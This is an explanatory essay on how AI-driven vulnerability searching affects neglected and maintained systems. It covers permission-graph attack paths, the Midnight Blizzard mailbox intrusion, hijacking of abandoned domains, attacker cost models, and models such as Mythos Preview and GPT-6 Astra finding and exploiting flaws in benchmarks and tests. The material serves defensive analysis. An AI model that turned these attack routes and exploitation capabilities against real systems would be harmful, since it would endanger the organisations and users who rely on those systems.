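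The issuer of a credential can sometimes act when the owner won't. GitGuardian and Google traced leaked private keys to the certificates that prove a website's identity, and sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 affected organisations. Fewer than one in ten replied. The researchers then contacted the authorities that had issued the certificates, and all the affected certificates were revoked.

GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets can do little harm because they open test systems or trivial data. The harm the others can do depends on what they connect to.

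### Permissions as a graph

Organisations usually review permissions one at a time, but an intruder cares where a series of them leads. This is easier to see if the organisation is drawn as a graph, with each account, machine, program or data store as a node. An arrow runs from one node to another if controlling the first lets a person read the second or gives them some control of it. An intruder who takes over one node can try to reach every node the arrows lead to, directly or through others.

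Suppose a company has six nodes joined by five arrows:

| From | To | Why somebody allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Test account | Build server | Testers need to assemble trial versions of software |
| Build server | Installation account | The server installs finished software overnight |
| Installation account | Room-booking program | The program needs regular updates |
| Room-booking program | Calendar account | The program has to see when people are free |
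| Calendar account | Finance director's mailbox | Meeting invitations arrive by email |

Each permission has a sensible reason, and none of the approvers would have agreed to let a tester read the finance director's mail. Together, however, the permissions form a path from the test account to the mailbox. The five approvals have created 15 pairs of nodes in which the first can reach the second, and ten of those are indirect connections that nobody approved.

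A path can be undocumented because one arrow is missing from the records, as presumably happened at Beacon, the charity software company with the leaked cloud key. In the example, though, the company could have complete records of all five arrows and still have no record of the route they form. It may have approved the arrows years apart, through different managers, and the tester who needed the first one may have left.

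Removing any of the five arrows breaks this route, but real networks have many routes, so it is harder to choose which arrow to remove. If the installation account could also update a second program that uses the calendar account, cutting off the room-booking program would not stop the intruder, who could use the second program instead. Cutting the test account off from the build server would still block the intruder.

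The graph shows how far an intruder could get, and most intruders won't get that far. Following an arrow may require passing a second login check, or may set off an alert. If each of the five steps had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole route would succeed only about a third of the time. A graph drawn from the company's records will also lack any arrow missing from those records, so somebody has to check it against the permissions the systems actually enforce.

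Owners can be wrong even about what their own keys give access to. Demir and colleagues found a key belonging to a developer of radio transmitter software that many drone and toy makers use. The developer told them that the key could only read public code, but after checking acknowledged that it gave full access. Someone who had found it first could have altered software that went into devices around the world.

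Demir and colleagues also found that the 119 working GitHub keys opened 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private, across 241 accounts. Some keys opened none and one opened 3,496, so a company that only counted its leaked keys would miss these differences in access.

### Midnight Blizzard: from a test account to executives' mail

A real attack on Microsoft followed a route much like the one in the table. In late November 2023 Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into an old Microsoft test account. By the time Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, the group had read the mail of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. At first it seems to have been looking for what Microsoft knew about the group itself.

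The test account belonged to a separate, non-production part of Microsoft's cloud. It had no multi-factor authentication, and the group got in by trying a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid notice. Microsoft (2024) explains that the group then found and took over an old test application with "elevated access to the Microsoft corporate environment". The group used that application's permissions to give its own applications access to company mailboxes.

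The arrows therefore ran from a test account to a test application, then to the corporate environment, and then to the mail. The first arrow alone would have exposed little more than a test area. The second was remarkable, and Microsoft's account does not explain why a test application still had such power over live systems. Astrix Security, which sells protection for this kind of access, offered the plausible guess that a programmer might have connected the application to live mailboxes for a trial and forgotten to delete it.

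Microsoft said that if the same team set up the test area today, company rules would require multi-factor authentication and other protections. These would make the first step much harder, but they would not by themselves remove the old application's permissions, and an intruder who reached the application some other way could still use them. To address this, Microsoft advises customers to look closely at powerful permissions held by unknown or unused identities.

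Microsoft said in its first disclosure that the attack "was not the result of a vulnerability" in its products or services. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who worked for a Microsoft competitor at the time, disagreed. The Stack quotes him as saying that the technique worked only on Microsoft's cloud login and email services, and that the attackers had used the same flaws against other companies. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a flaw. If an attacker uses a dangerous permission in a product that was granted by the organization running it, there may be nothing to patch, but the product's maker could still have made such permissions harder to grant or easier to see.

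People email each other passwords and keys, so each stolen mailbox could open paths to more systems. In March 2024 Microsoft reported that the group had used information from the stolen mail to reach some of its source code and internal systems. The group was also trying out secrets it had found, as AI models did with exposed credentials in attacks in 2026. Customers had sent Microsoft some of those secrets, and the company had to warn them. Neither Microsoft's records nor a customer's would have shown a path from a Microsoft test account to the customer's systems.

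### Names that nobody holds any more

Some systems rely on a name or address rather than on a particular machine. A company's address records may direct visitors for one part of its website to a rented cloud server, or a program may fetch its updates from a named storage folder. When the company stops renting the server, lets a domain lapse or deletes the folder, somebody else may be able to take the address or name. If other systems still trust it, the new holder receives their visitors or supplies their updates without stealing anything.

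In *All Your DNS Records Point to Us* (2016), Daiping Liu, Shuai Hao and Haining Wang found 467 leftover address records that an outsider could exploit, spread over 277 of the 10,000 most popular websites and 52 university domains. These were well-known organisations with technical staff, so the problem is not confined to small firms with no one to remove old records.

In 2024 the security company watchTowr paid about $20 for a lapsed domain that had once hosted the official directory of owners for web addresses ending in .mobi. More than 135,000 systems sent queries to it within days. Some organisations that issue website certificates were still using the old directory to check who owned an address, so the domain's holder might have been able to obtain a certificate for someone else's website.

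In a second study, published in February 2025, watchTowr registered about 150 abandoned storage names on Amazon's cloud for a little over $400. Over two months it received more than eight million requests from networks including those of governments, armed forces and banks. Many requests were for software updates and other files that the requesting systems might then have run. The request count doesn't show how many systems could have been compromised, because one machine can send thousands of requests and some systems would have rejected a file without a valid signature. watchTowr also has a commercial interest in the findings, since it sells monitoring of exposed systems. After watchTowr reported the names, Amazon made them unavailable for reuse.

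An inventory that would have protected TalkTalk could completely miss an abandoned name. The bank may know and patch every machine it owns, while its software still requests updates from a name abandoned by a supplier or by a volunteer project that closed years ago. To find such names, the bank would need a list of the outside names its systems trust and a way to learn when one changes owner.

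## How cheap searching removes the protection of being overlooked

Anyone could have registered the abandoned storage names that watchTowr took over, yet criminals had apparently left them alone. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley asks more broadly why only a small fraction of internet users seem to come to harm each year when most neglect basic precautions. He argues that attacks cost money and most people are not worth the expense. If the same is true of neglected systems, cheaper searching exposes them to attack even when the systems themselves have not changed.

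### Why attackers left most targets alone

Herley's later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, notes that there are too few attackers for every internet user to face one who keeps trying until something works, as security advice often imagines. Even if there were two million attackers, two billion users would outnumber them by 1,000 to one. Attackers have to choose, so most assets escape "not because they are impregnable, but because they are not targeted".

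Giving each victim personal attention is expensive. Herley compares a real spam campaign, which sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800, with a criminal who spends an hour on each victim. If that hour costs the minimum wage, $2,800 pays for attacks on 386 victims. In an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues that Herley cites, 72% of people fell for emails tailored to them, against 16% for generic ones. But the spammer reaches about 900,000 people for every one the other criminal reaches, so a success rate 4.5 times as high makes up little of the difference. An attacker who works by hand therefore has to find victims worth far more than average.

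A profit-seeking attacker will therefore examine a target only if

chance of success × gain > cost of looking

The cost has to include every step from finding the victim to turning access into money, and the chance of success accounts for failed attempts.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows how this can protect people with very bad habits. Suppose 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as a password, and a program can find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. An attacker would then get into one account for every million people tried. If 100 attackers try this, they all get into the same account and have to share whatever is in it. Each loses money, so they give up, and the customers with bad passwords stay safe because so few others share their habit. Florêncio and Herley conclude that how common a weakness is matters at least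 as much as how serious it is.

The model covers attacks on consumers by strangers who want money. It leaves out attackers who want one particular victim, and spies, who don't need to make a profit. An organisation's old server may also be worth much more than the average email account. So the argument explains why opportunistic criminals might ignore a neglected system, but it doesn't apply to an organisation that somebody has already singled out.

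### What happens when the cost of looking falls

Suppose a country has 2,200 systems in four groups. All the numbers here are invented. For simplicity, attackers examine a system once if doing so is profitable, and the owner loses whatever the attacker gains.

| Group | Systems | Chance of success | Gain from a success | Expected gain per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected, valuable | 100 | 20% | $10,000 | $2,000 |
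| Neglected, minor | 1,000 | 20% | $500 | $100 |
| Well-kept, valuable | 100 | 2% | $150,000 | $3,000 |
| Well-kept, minor | 1,000 | 2% | $7,500 | $150 |

When a search costs $1,000, attackers examine only the valuable systems. The 1,000 minor, neglected systems are easy to break into, but getting into one takes five searches on average, so an attacker would spend $5,000 to gain $500. At $50 a search, the attacker would spend only $250 for the same gain, so all 1,000 are worth examining.

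The same figures show what happens to the neglected systems' share of the losses.

| Cost of a search | Expected loss, neglected | Expected loss, well-kept | Neglected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | 40% |
| $120 | $200,000 | $450,000 | 31% |
| $50 | $300,000 | $450,000 | 40% |
| $50, after owners of well-kept systems halve the chance of success | $300,000 | $225,000 | 57% |

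As the cost falls from $1,000 to $50, losses from neglected systems rise by half, which is the weak conclusion. Their share of total losses is still 40%, because losses from well-kept systems also rise by half. The share rises only if losses from neglected systems grow proportionally faster than losses from well-kept ones. At a cost of $120, the share is lower, because the minor well-kept systems are worth slightly more to attackers and become worth examining first.

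In the last row, owners of well-kept systems have used the same kind of search to find and fix their own flaws. The neglected share rises above its starting level only after they do this. Cheap searching alone therefore supports only the weak conclusion, and the strong one also depends on how well these other owners respond.

Cheap searching also doesn't help an attacker who can't sell what it turns up. If turning each break-in into money cost an extra $300, the minor neglected systems would not be worth a $50 search. Florêncio and Herley cite reports that stolen bank logins sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account because getting the money out was hard. If agents find many more ways in, the price of access could fall further. That would limit attackers' profits, but it wouldn't necessarily protect the owners, who might have several intruders instead of one.

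### The chance that an attacker finds at least one weakness

An intruder may need only one of an organisation's neglected assets. If an attacker has the same chance *p* of finding each of *N* weaknesses, and the finds are independent, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Here 1 − *p* is the chance of missing a particular weakness, and raising it to the power *N* gives the chance of missing them all. With 100 weaknesses and a 1% chance of finding each, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If easier searching raises the 1% to 5%, the chance of finding at least one rises to more than 99%.

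Weaknesses are often not independent, meaning that finding one changes the chance of finding another. If an organisation set up 100 servers from one faulty template, an attacker will find either all 100 or none, depending on whether they know about the fault. The chance of finding at least one is then 1%, not 63%. Applying the formula to similar machines therefore greatly overstates the risk of a first break-in, and may understate how bad it would be.

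Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that copies of a computer worm all try the same thing, so defences that stop one copy usually stop the rest. AI agents that repeatedly attack a single system might vary their methods enough for later attempts to have a real chance of succeeding after earlier ones fail.

Lohn models a system with several layers of defence, in which an attempt succeeds only if every layer fails. In one example, each layer fails 43% of the time. With ten such layers, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is about 0.1%. By the same formula, a forgotten server with only one layer is safe while nobody attacks it, but has a 94% chance of being breached within five attempts.

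After that, though, further attempts hardly change the danger to the forgotten server. For the ten-layer system, an increase from five attempts to 5,000 raises the chance of a breach from 0.1% to 66%. Its owner can bring that back to roughly 0.1% by adding eight more layers, and Lohn's main finding is that modest improvements of this kind can offset enormous increases in attacks. Without them, the risk to a well-kept system could grow much faster than the risk to a server that was already easy to break into.

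Attackers who remember how they beat each layer of defense are harder to stop, because the layers only delay them and the defender has to detect them in time. Lohn gives an example with 15 layers that take about 20 attempts each to beat, where the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. Even 100,000 such attackers would together have less than a 5% chance of producing one undetected breach. On a forgotten server that nobody monitors, all of them would eventually get in.

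These models assume that layers fail independently, and real ones often don't. One stolen administrator's password may get an intruder past several at once.

### What language models change for a criminal

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used a similar cost model in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* to examine how large language models would affect crime. In their version, an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an attack on it. That cost doesn't fall in proportion when software has fewer users, so popular software has been the better target.

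To test whether a model could make unpopular software worth attacking, the researchers chose 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. They gave the code to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and asked it to report any flaws. It flagged 54 extensions, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 19 were vulnerable, three of them severely. One extension took its settings from an expired web domain, much like those in watchTowr's studies. Only one developer replied when the researchers reported the flaws.

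Having the model read the extensions cost $270, or $1.35 per extension and $90 per severe flaw, not counting the researchers' time. Carlini and colleagues judged this too expensive to be a viable business. Companies with millions of users paid an average of only $501 for reports of similar flaws, and a flaw in a program with a few hundred users would be worth much less.

Their other reason for thinking the threat was not yet practical was that the model could not build working attacks, so a person had to test every report. But the OpenAI models that got through AISI's Zero Energy network in December 2026 went from searching to breaking in without human help. The price of a given level of ability was also falling quickly even before the Chrome test. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was better at spotting passwords in emails than the original GPT-4, at less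 than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price.

Models can also increase what a criminal gains from a break-in, by reading whatever is on the machine. Carlini and colleagues tested this on about half a million emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional tool for detecting sensitive data found slightly more than 300 passwords, and nearly a third of its reports were wrong. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of its reports were right. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, so using a model would be worthwhile only if a criminal valued the extra passwords at more than about 40 cents each.

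The difference was larger for scanned paper. In 83,741 pages of government files on the assassination of President Kennedy, a model correctly identified 708 social security numbers, some of them handwritten. Conventional text recognition followed by a search found 142. Scanned forms on an old file server might hardly have been worth stealing, because somebody would have had to read them.

### The objection that scanners already did this

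Attackers could already find exposed machines without AI. Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, launched in 2009. ZMap, a free scanner that researchers at the University of Michigan released in 2013, could check nearly every internet address then in common use for one type of service in less than an hour. If listing exposed machines has been this easy for more than a decade, forgotten machines lost the protection of being overlooked long before AI agents arrived. Lohn similarly argues that network scans are already automated and that AI may not speed them up much.

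The objection is right about well-known products with published flaws, as the speed of the first Equifax intrusion showed. Owners who think nobody has noticed their old Exchange server have almost certainly been wrong for years.

When a scanner has not been programmed to recognise a system, it can record little more than that the machine responds and perhaps which software it runs. With a custom-built interface like the one at Optus, somebody had to examine the responses, guess what the system was for and experiment with it.

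If a scan finds 10,000 unfamiliar machines and a skilled person needs half an hour to understand each, examining them all would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. The person will pick the 100 that look most promising and leave the rest alone. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, an agent could spend half an hour on every machine for about $55,000, and many copies could share the work. The search would pay for itself if the machines were worth an average of $5.50 each to the attacker.

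Lower costs per target also make it easier for attackers to choose whom to attack. Herley gives an example in which one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to make a profit. The attacker must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among targets worth attacking as among the rest, and such signs are rare. If each attempt became 100 times cheaper, the attacker would need only one success in 2,000, and a sign five times as common would be enough.

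Intruders also search a network after breaking in. Carlini and colleagues describe this search as a mix of expensive human investigation and cheaper automated tools that miss more. They expected language models to bring the tools closer to what a person can do, but did not test this. An agent can read an internal page, notice a mention of a test account, and check what the account opens. People can do this too, but they get tired and skip dull leads.

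Given this objection, the claim about neglected systems still holds, but for fewer of them. Although agents add little danger to old products that scanners already recognise, they add more to systems that were easy to list but took effort to understand, such as custom-built interfaces, undocumented paths and leaked keys whose owners never recorded what they open.

### Secrecy as a defence

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should need to be secret, and users should be able to change it easily. Engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to computer systems, and they criticize designs that ignore it as "security through obscurity."

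A forgotten server depends on obscurity by accident. Its address is in effect a secret, but once an attacker learns it, the owner can't change it, because the owner doesn't know the server exists.

Secrecy can still have some value under this principle. Hiding how a system works forces an attacker to put more effort into searching for weaknesses, which may be enough to protect a target of little value. But an owner who relies on secrecy is assuming that searching will continue to take a lot of effort.

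In spring 2026 NHS England, the body that runs England's health service, decided to restrict access to its source code, much of which it had published on GitHub, where other organisations could reuse it. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes new internal guidance under which "all source code repositories must be private by default" from 11 May, with exceptions only for an "explicit and exceptional need". The guidance cited advances in AI models that can take in and reason about code on a large scale, and named Anthropic's Mythos. A spokesperson said that NHS England was "temporarily restricting access" to some code while it assessed the effect of these models.

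HSJ, a trade magazine for the health service, reported that researchers with access to Mythos had prompted the decision by telling NHS England that the model could find flaws in open source software used across the service. One of those researchers said that restricting access to the code "will not improve security".

There is a reasonable case for the closure. Code can reveal how a system fits together and how its owners have configured it, and a model can easily read all of it. Saif Abed, who runs a cybersecurity advisory firm, told Digital Health News that the closure was a "sensible temporary step", to be followed by a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to deal with it. On 14 May the Government Digital Service and the science and technology department published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It advises departments to keep code open by default,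 but acknowledges that published code can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty and speed up analysis", and that AI may increase the effect.

The critics' best argument is that the code was already public. FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026), a statement from a European charity that promotes free software, points out that closing a repository does not remove existing copies and attackers can still study the running systems. Kimmich and John (2026), in *Open by Default After AI*, report that independent researchers had archived the affected code by mid-May. Estimates of how many repositories NHS England had closed by then ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850. Critics also object that NHS England published no account of the threat it had in mind.

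Kimmich and John also argue, less convincingly, that a closure meant to guard against one restricted model would soon be out of date, because AISI found freely downloadable models only four or five months behind the leading ones in July 2026. But if more attackers can read code cheaply, keeping unpublished code from them becomes more useful. The shrinking gap does show that NHS England had little time to fix its flaws.

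Terence Eden, who used to lead open technology policy at the NHS's digital arm, went further in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (2026), calling the decision "bizarre and irresponsible" and the fears behind it unfounded. "Unfounded" is too strong, given what the government concedes in its guidance.

The closure makes most sense for code that NHS England had not yet published. Closing code that others have already copied is like removing leaked keys from a website without cancelling them, as some website owners did in *Keys on Doormats*. New searchers may find less, but anyone with a copy still has it, and the flaw remains.

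Even for new code, secrecy has a drawback, because outsiders can't report flaws in code they can't see. This drawback may have been small in the past. Carlini and colleagues observe that honest researchers, like attackers, tend to ignore software with few users, since finding flaws in it brings them little money or recognition. Both groups probably overlooked an obscure NHS repository. But models also make it easier for honest researchers to review such code, and NHS England closed off their access just as this was happening.

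The government's guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, says that making code private does not replace having an owner and a way to install fixes. A department that can't maintain a system safely should repair or retire it. The guidance also warns that making code private can become "a one-way door", because private code drifts further from what a team could safely publish. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) reported on 23 November 2026 that NHS England was still withdrawing code more than six months after the temporary restriction began, although its own service standard requires new code to be "open and reusable".

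## Old flaws in software that is still maintained

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found flaws in some of the most carefully maintained open source software, including some that people had missed for decades. NHS England began closing its own code the next month, worried about what the model might find there.

Those findings are a hard test of the fourth premise, that well-kept systems weaken more slowly than neglected ones. The code was old, but its active maintainers cared about security.

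### What Mythos Preview found

OpenBSD is a security-focused operating system often used in firewalls and routers. In 1998 its developers added a feature that lets a computer acknowledge to the sender exactly which parts of a transmission have arrived. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in that code, which would have let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over a network.

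The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service relies on. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Human reviewers had missed it since then, as had the automated tools that feed FFmpeg millions of random video files to see whether it crashes. The researchers thought an attacker would struggle to do more with the flaw than crash the program.

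The researchers ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. The model found the 27-year-old flaw in a run that cost under $50, and the other runs produced several dozen more findings. Nobody could have known in advance which run would find the flaw, so $20,000 is a fairer measure of what it cost to find.

Neither flaw was technical debt in the sense used here. Nobody at OpenBSD had put off the repair, because nobody knew about the flaw. An organisation could have installed every OpenBSD update on release day and still have had the flaw for 27 years.

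Actively maintained software can also contain many undiscovered flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser after testing it with Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The previous Claude model had found 22, according to a security executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'*.

Well-maintained software also becomes more vulnerable when a better tool for finding flaws appears. It is less clear whether this happens as fast as in neglected software, because Anthropic's researchers deliberately chose heavily audited code. They reasoned that its easy flaws had already been removed, which made it a good test of the model. A comparison would require the same search on abandoned programs of similar size. Carlini and colleagues expect that projects that have never used AI to look for flaws could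 find many hundreds with ordinary, publicly available models.

### Why the model found so little in curl

The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from curl, a data transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. In *curl up 2026 summary*, curl's founder, Stenberg (2026), describes receiving a Mythos Preview report on 6 May that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. After several hours' work, curl's security team confirmed one, which it rated low severity. Three others were false alarms about behaviour already described in curl's documentation, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability.

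Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing". But other AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, which left fewer flaws for the model to find. The result suggests that maintainers who keep searching can fix many of the flaws that a stronger model would otherwise find.

By late May, researchers using AI were sending curl more than one security report a day, and the project had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. One scan by a strong model had plainly missed many flaws. But all the flaws of the last few years were of low or medium severity, and the most recent serious one dated from October 2023. *curl on OSS-Scanner* discusses another AI scan, which found problems so trivial that Stenberg thought curl might reconsider taking part. Years of care seem to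 have left curl with many flaws but few dangerous ones.

### What happened to the reports

Once somebody finds a flaw, a maintainer has to fix it. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws its models have found in open source software. On 2 November, the totals were as follows.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
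| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the reported flaws. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some projects release fixes without announcing them. Some of the reports may also be wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without an outside review. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic lowered three totals between October and November, mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

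Outsiders can check only the findings whose details Anthropic has published. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, complained in June that the dashboard had listed just 27 fixed flaws in the nearly three weeks since its launch.

The shortage of people affects every stage. The outside firms have confirmed thousands of flaws that Anthropic has yet to report to maintainers, and several maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. By then, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so the average presumably leaves out flaws that take longer to fix.

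Stenberg's account explains the delay. For each report, somebody has to check the claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and write a public advisory. Reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg, who already worked about 50 hours a week on curl, was working more than ever and thinking of cutting back.

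Companies can more easily fix flaws in code they maintain themselves. Anthropic says customers of its code-scanning product fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Maintained software therefore ranges from a browser with paid security engineers to a widely used library that depends on a few overworked people.

### How benchmarks measure the search

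Anthropic's searches found real flaws, but they don't allow a fair comparison between models. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a definite test of success.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) collects 1,507 past flaws from 188 open source projects that Google continuously tests with random inputs. In the main task, an agent receives the code from before the repair and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. To succeed, it must produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one, which shows that it has triggered the right flaw.

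GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, solved about 9% of the tasks with the description and 3.5% without it. The test without the description is closer to the situation of someone looking for an unknown flaw.

In the researchers' own tests, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of the full set, and GPT-5 solved 22% of a 300-task sample when allowed to reason at length. TrendAI, a security company, has since reported 97% for its own system. Nearly a third of that system's successes involved no AI, and on about a quarter of the tasks random testing did better than hours of AI reasoning. The rise from 22% to 97% therefore reflects both better models and better ways of combining them with older tools.

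The agents that Wang and colleagues tested also found flaws they had not been asked to find. Nine were previously unknown and had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. In 18 other cases, the agents showed that a maintainer's repair had been incomplete. The team then had agents search 431 projects without hints, and they found 25 more unknown flaws. The agents used 2025 models, and Google was already testing the projects, so agents could find old flaws in maintained software before Mythos Preview.

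CVE-Bench and BountyBench are much smaller. Wang and colleagues count 40 known flaws in CVE-Bench, taken from 26 real projects. *BountyBench* (2025) uses 25 working systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485, which makes it possible to put a dollar value on what an agent achieves. Agents must detect a new flaw, exploit a given one or repair a given one. For detection, *BountyBench* uses a success test that works for many kinds of flaw, whereas CyberGym's crash test detects mainly memory-handling mistakes. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the CyberGym approach to the whole sequence of finding, demonstrating and repairing a flaw, using 920 flaws from 139 projects.

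High benchmark scores leave little room to tell the best models apart. Epoch AI, a research group, found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Models may also have read about the flaws during training. In 2025, Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing results on flaws that became public before and after each model's training data ended, and found no significant difference. But every flaw in CyberGym was public by April 2025, so this check is of little use for newer models.

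OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because of concerns about contamination, OpenAI then built a test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

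### FrontierCyber: real systems without planted flaws

The security company Irregular went further and built much of its test without known answers. *FrontierCyber* describes challenges on real phones, databases, software libraries and online services. The model gets a target, a starting position and a goal, such as reading a protected file, but no hint about how to achieve it. Irregular plants no flaws, and in current software it may not know of any. To prove success, the model has to recover a hidden value that it could reach only by achieving the goal.

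In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are rough. Irregular has to predict difficulty without knowing the solution. Its staff consider, among other things, how complex the system is, how strong its defences are and how closely experts have already examined the code.

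That makes the table a weak test of the fourth premise. GPT-6 Astra gained 49 percentage points on the easy challenges, 15 on the medium ones and 22 on the hard ones, and solved none of the elite ones. If scrutiny and strong defences no longer mattered, it should have done about equally well at every level. We would expect these results if better models endanger poorly defended systems first. But difficulty also depends on the goal and the model's starting position, so the table can't separate the effect of upkeep from these other factors.

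Some of the successes involved known flaws in older versions of software. Others involved new flaws, including one in the latest version of a widely used database that would let an attacker run commands on the server. The model also broke into a common browser, although Irregular had switched off a protective layer that ordinary users have. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI reports a stronger result from its own expert-led assessments, in which the model escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running it.

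### What the agents did not have to find

In all these tests, somebody tells the agent what to attack. CyberGym also supplies the source code and usually a description of the flaw. Before attacking TalkTalk's inherited web pages, an attacker would have had to discover that they existed, work out whose they were and notice that they led to customer data, and none of these benchmarks measures that work.

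The tests also concentrate on mistakes in software. Optus's API allegedly failed to check who was making a request, which would not have crashed anything, so CyberGym's method could not have detected the fault. A former employee's password that still works isn't a software flaw. BountyBench covers more kinds of flaw. FrontierCyber sometimes requires a model to search within its target, for example to work out which of a phone's many components might give it access to a file, but the model is given the phone at the start.

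Good scores therefore show that agents can do the difficult part of an attack once they have reached the software, but the scores are not direct evidence that agents are good at finding forgotten assets. Tests on whole simulated networks come closer to measuring that ability.

### The "forced correction"

In May 2026 the NCSC warned British organisations to prepare for the consequences of this search for flaws. Computer Weekly quotes Ollie Whitehouse, a chief technology officer at the agency, predicting a "forced correction" of technical debt across open source, commercial and other software. Makers had been able to leave hidden flaws alone while few people could find them, but would now have to deal with many at once.

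Everyone else would then face a "patch wave", a rush of updates to install. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* explains that AI could quickly expose flaws that might once have taken years to emerge. Whitehouse advised organisations to turn on automatic updates where they could and to start with internet-facing systems.

Whitehouse attributed the threat to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". That may have understated the threat even then, since Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. But the model was not available to the public at the time, so Whitehouse's description probably fitted most attackers.

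The first signs of a rise in patches and published vulnerabilities had appeared by late May. Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its monthly number of patches to "continue trending larger for some time". Stenberg expected curl to publish 30 vulnerabilities before the middle of the year and at least 60 by the end of it. Curl had published 188 in its history up to that May.

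A software maker clears a flaw from its own backlog by shipping a fix, but its customers then have to test and install the update. If the number of updates rises from 50 a month to 250 and the same two people install them, the customer will fall behind, and the uninstalled fixes will add to its own technical debt.

### From a private report to a public fix

Curl's handling of the flaw that Mythos Preview found is an example of the process going well. Curl's security team received the report on 6 May, confirmed the flaw within hours of work, and scheduled the repair for version 8.21.0 in late June. They kept the details private until then, which gave them time to prepare the fix and meant that users would learn of the flaw when a fix was available.

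By long-standing convention, researchers usually publish the details of a flaw 90 days after finding it or about 45 days after a fix becomes available, whichever comes first. Anthropic follows a similar policy.

The curl project updated its public vulnerability records on 24 June, seven weeks after the Mythos Preview report arrived. The records list every affected version, so owners can tell whether they need to update. For one flaw, the list goes back to version 7.10.6, released in 2003.

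The same list of published flaws is useful to an attacker. Suppose a television contains a ten-year-old copy of curl and its maker no longer issues updates. Curl's maintainers may have fixed a flaw within weeks, but only the television's maker can install the fixed version. Once the flaw is published, an attacker no longer has to discover it independently, because anyone can look up whether that copy has it.

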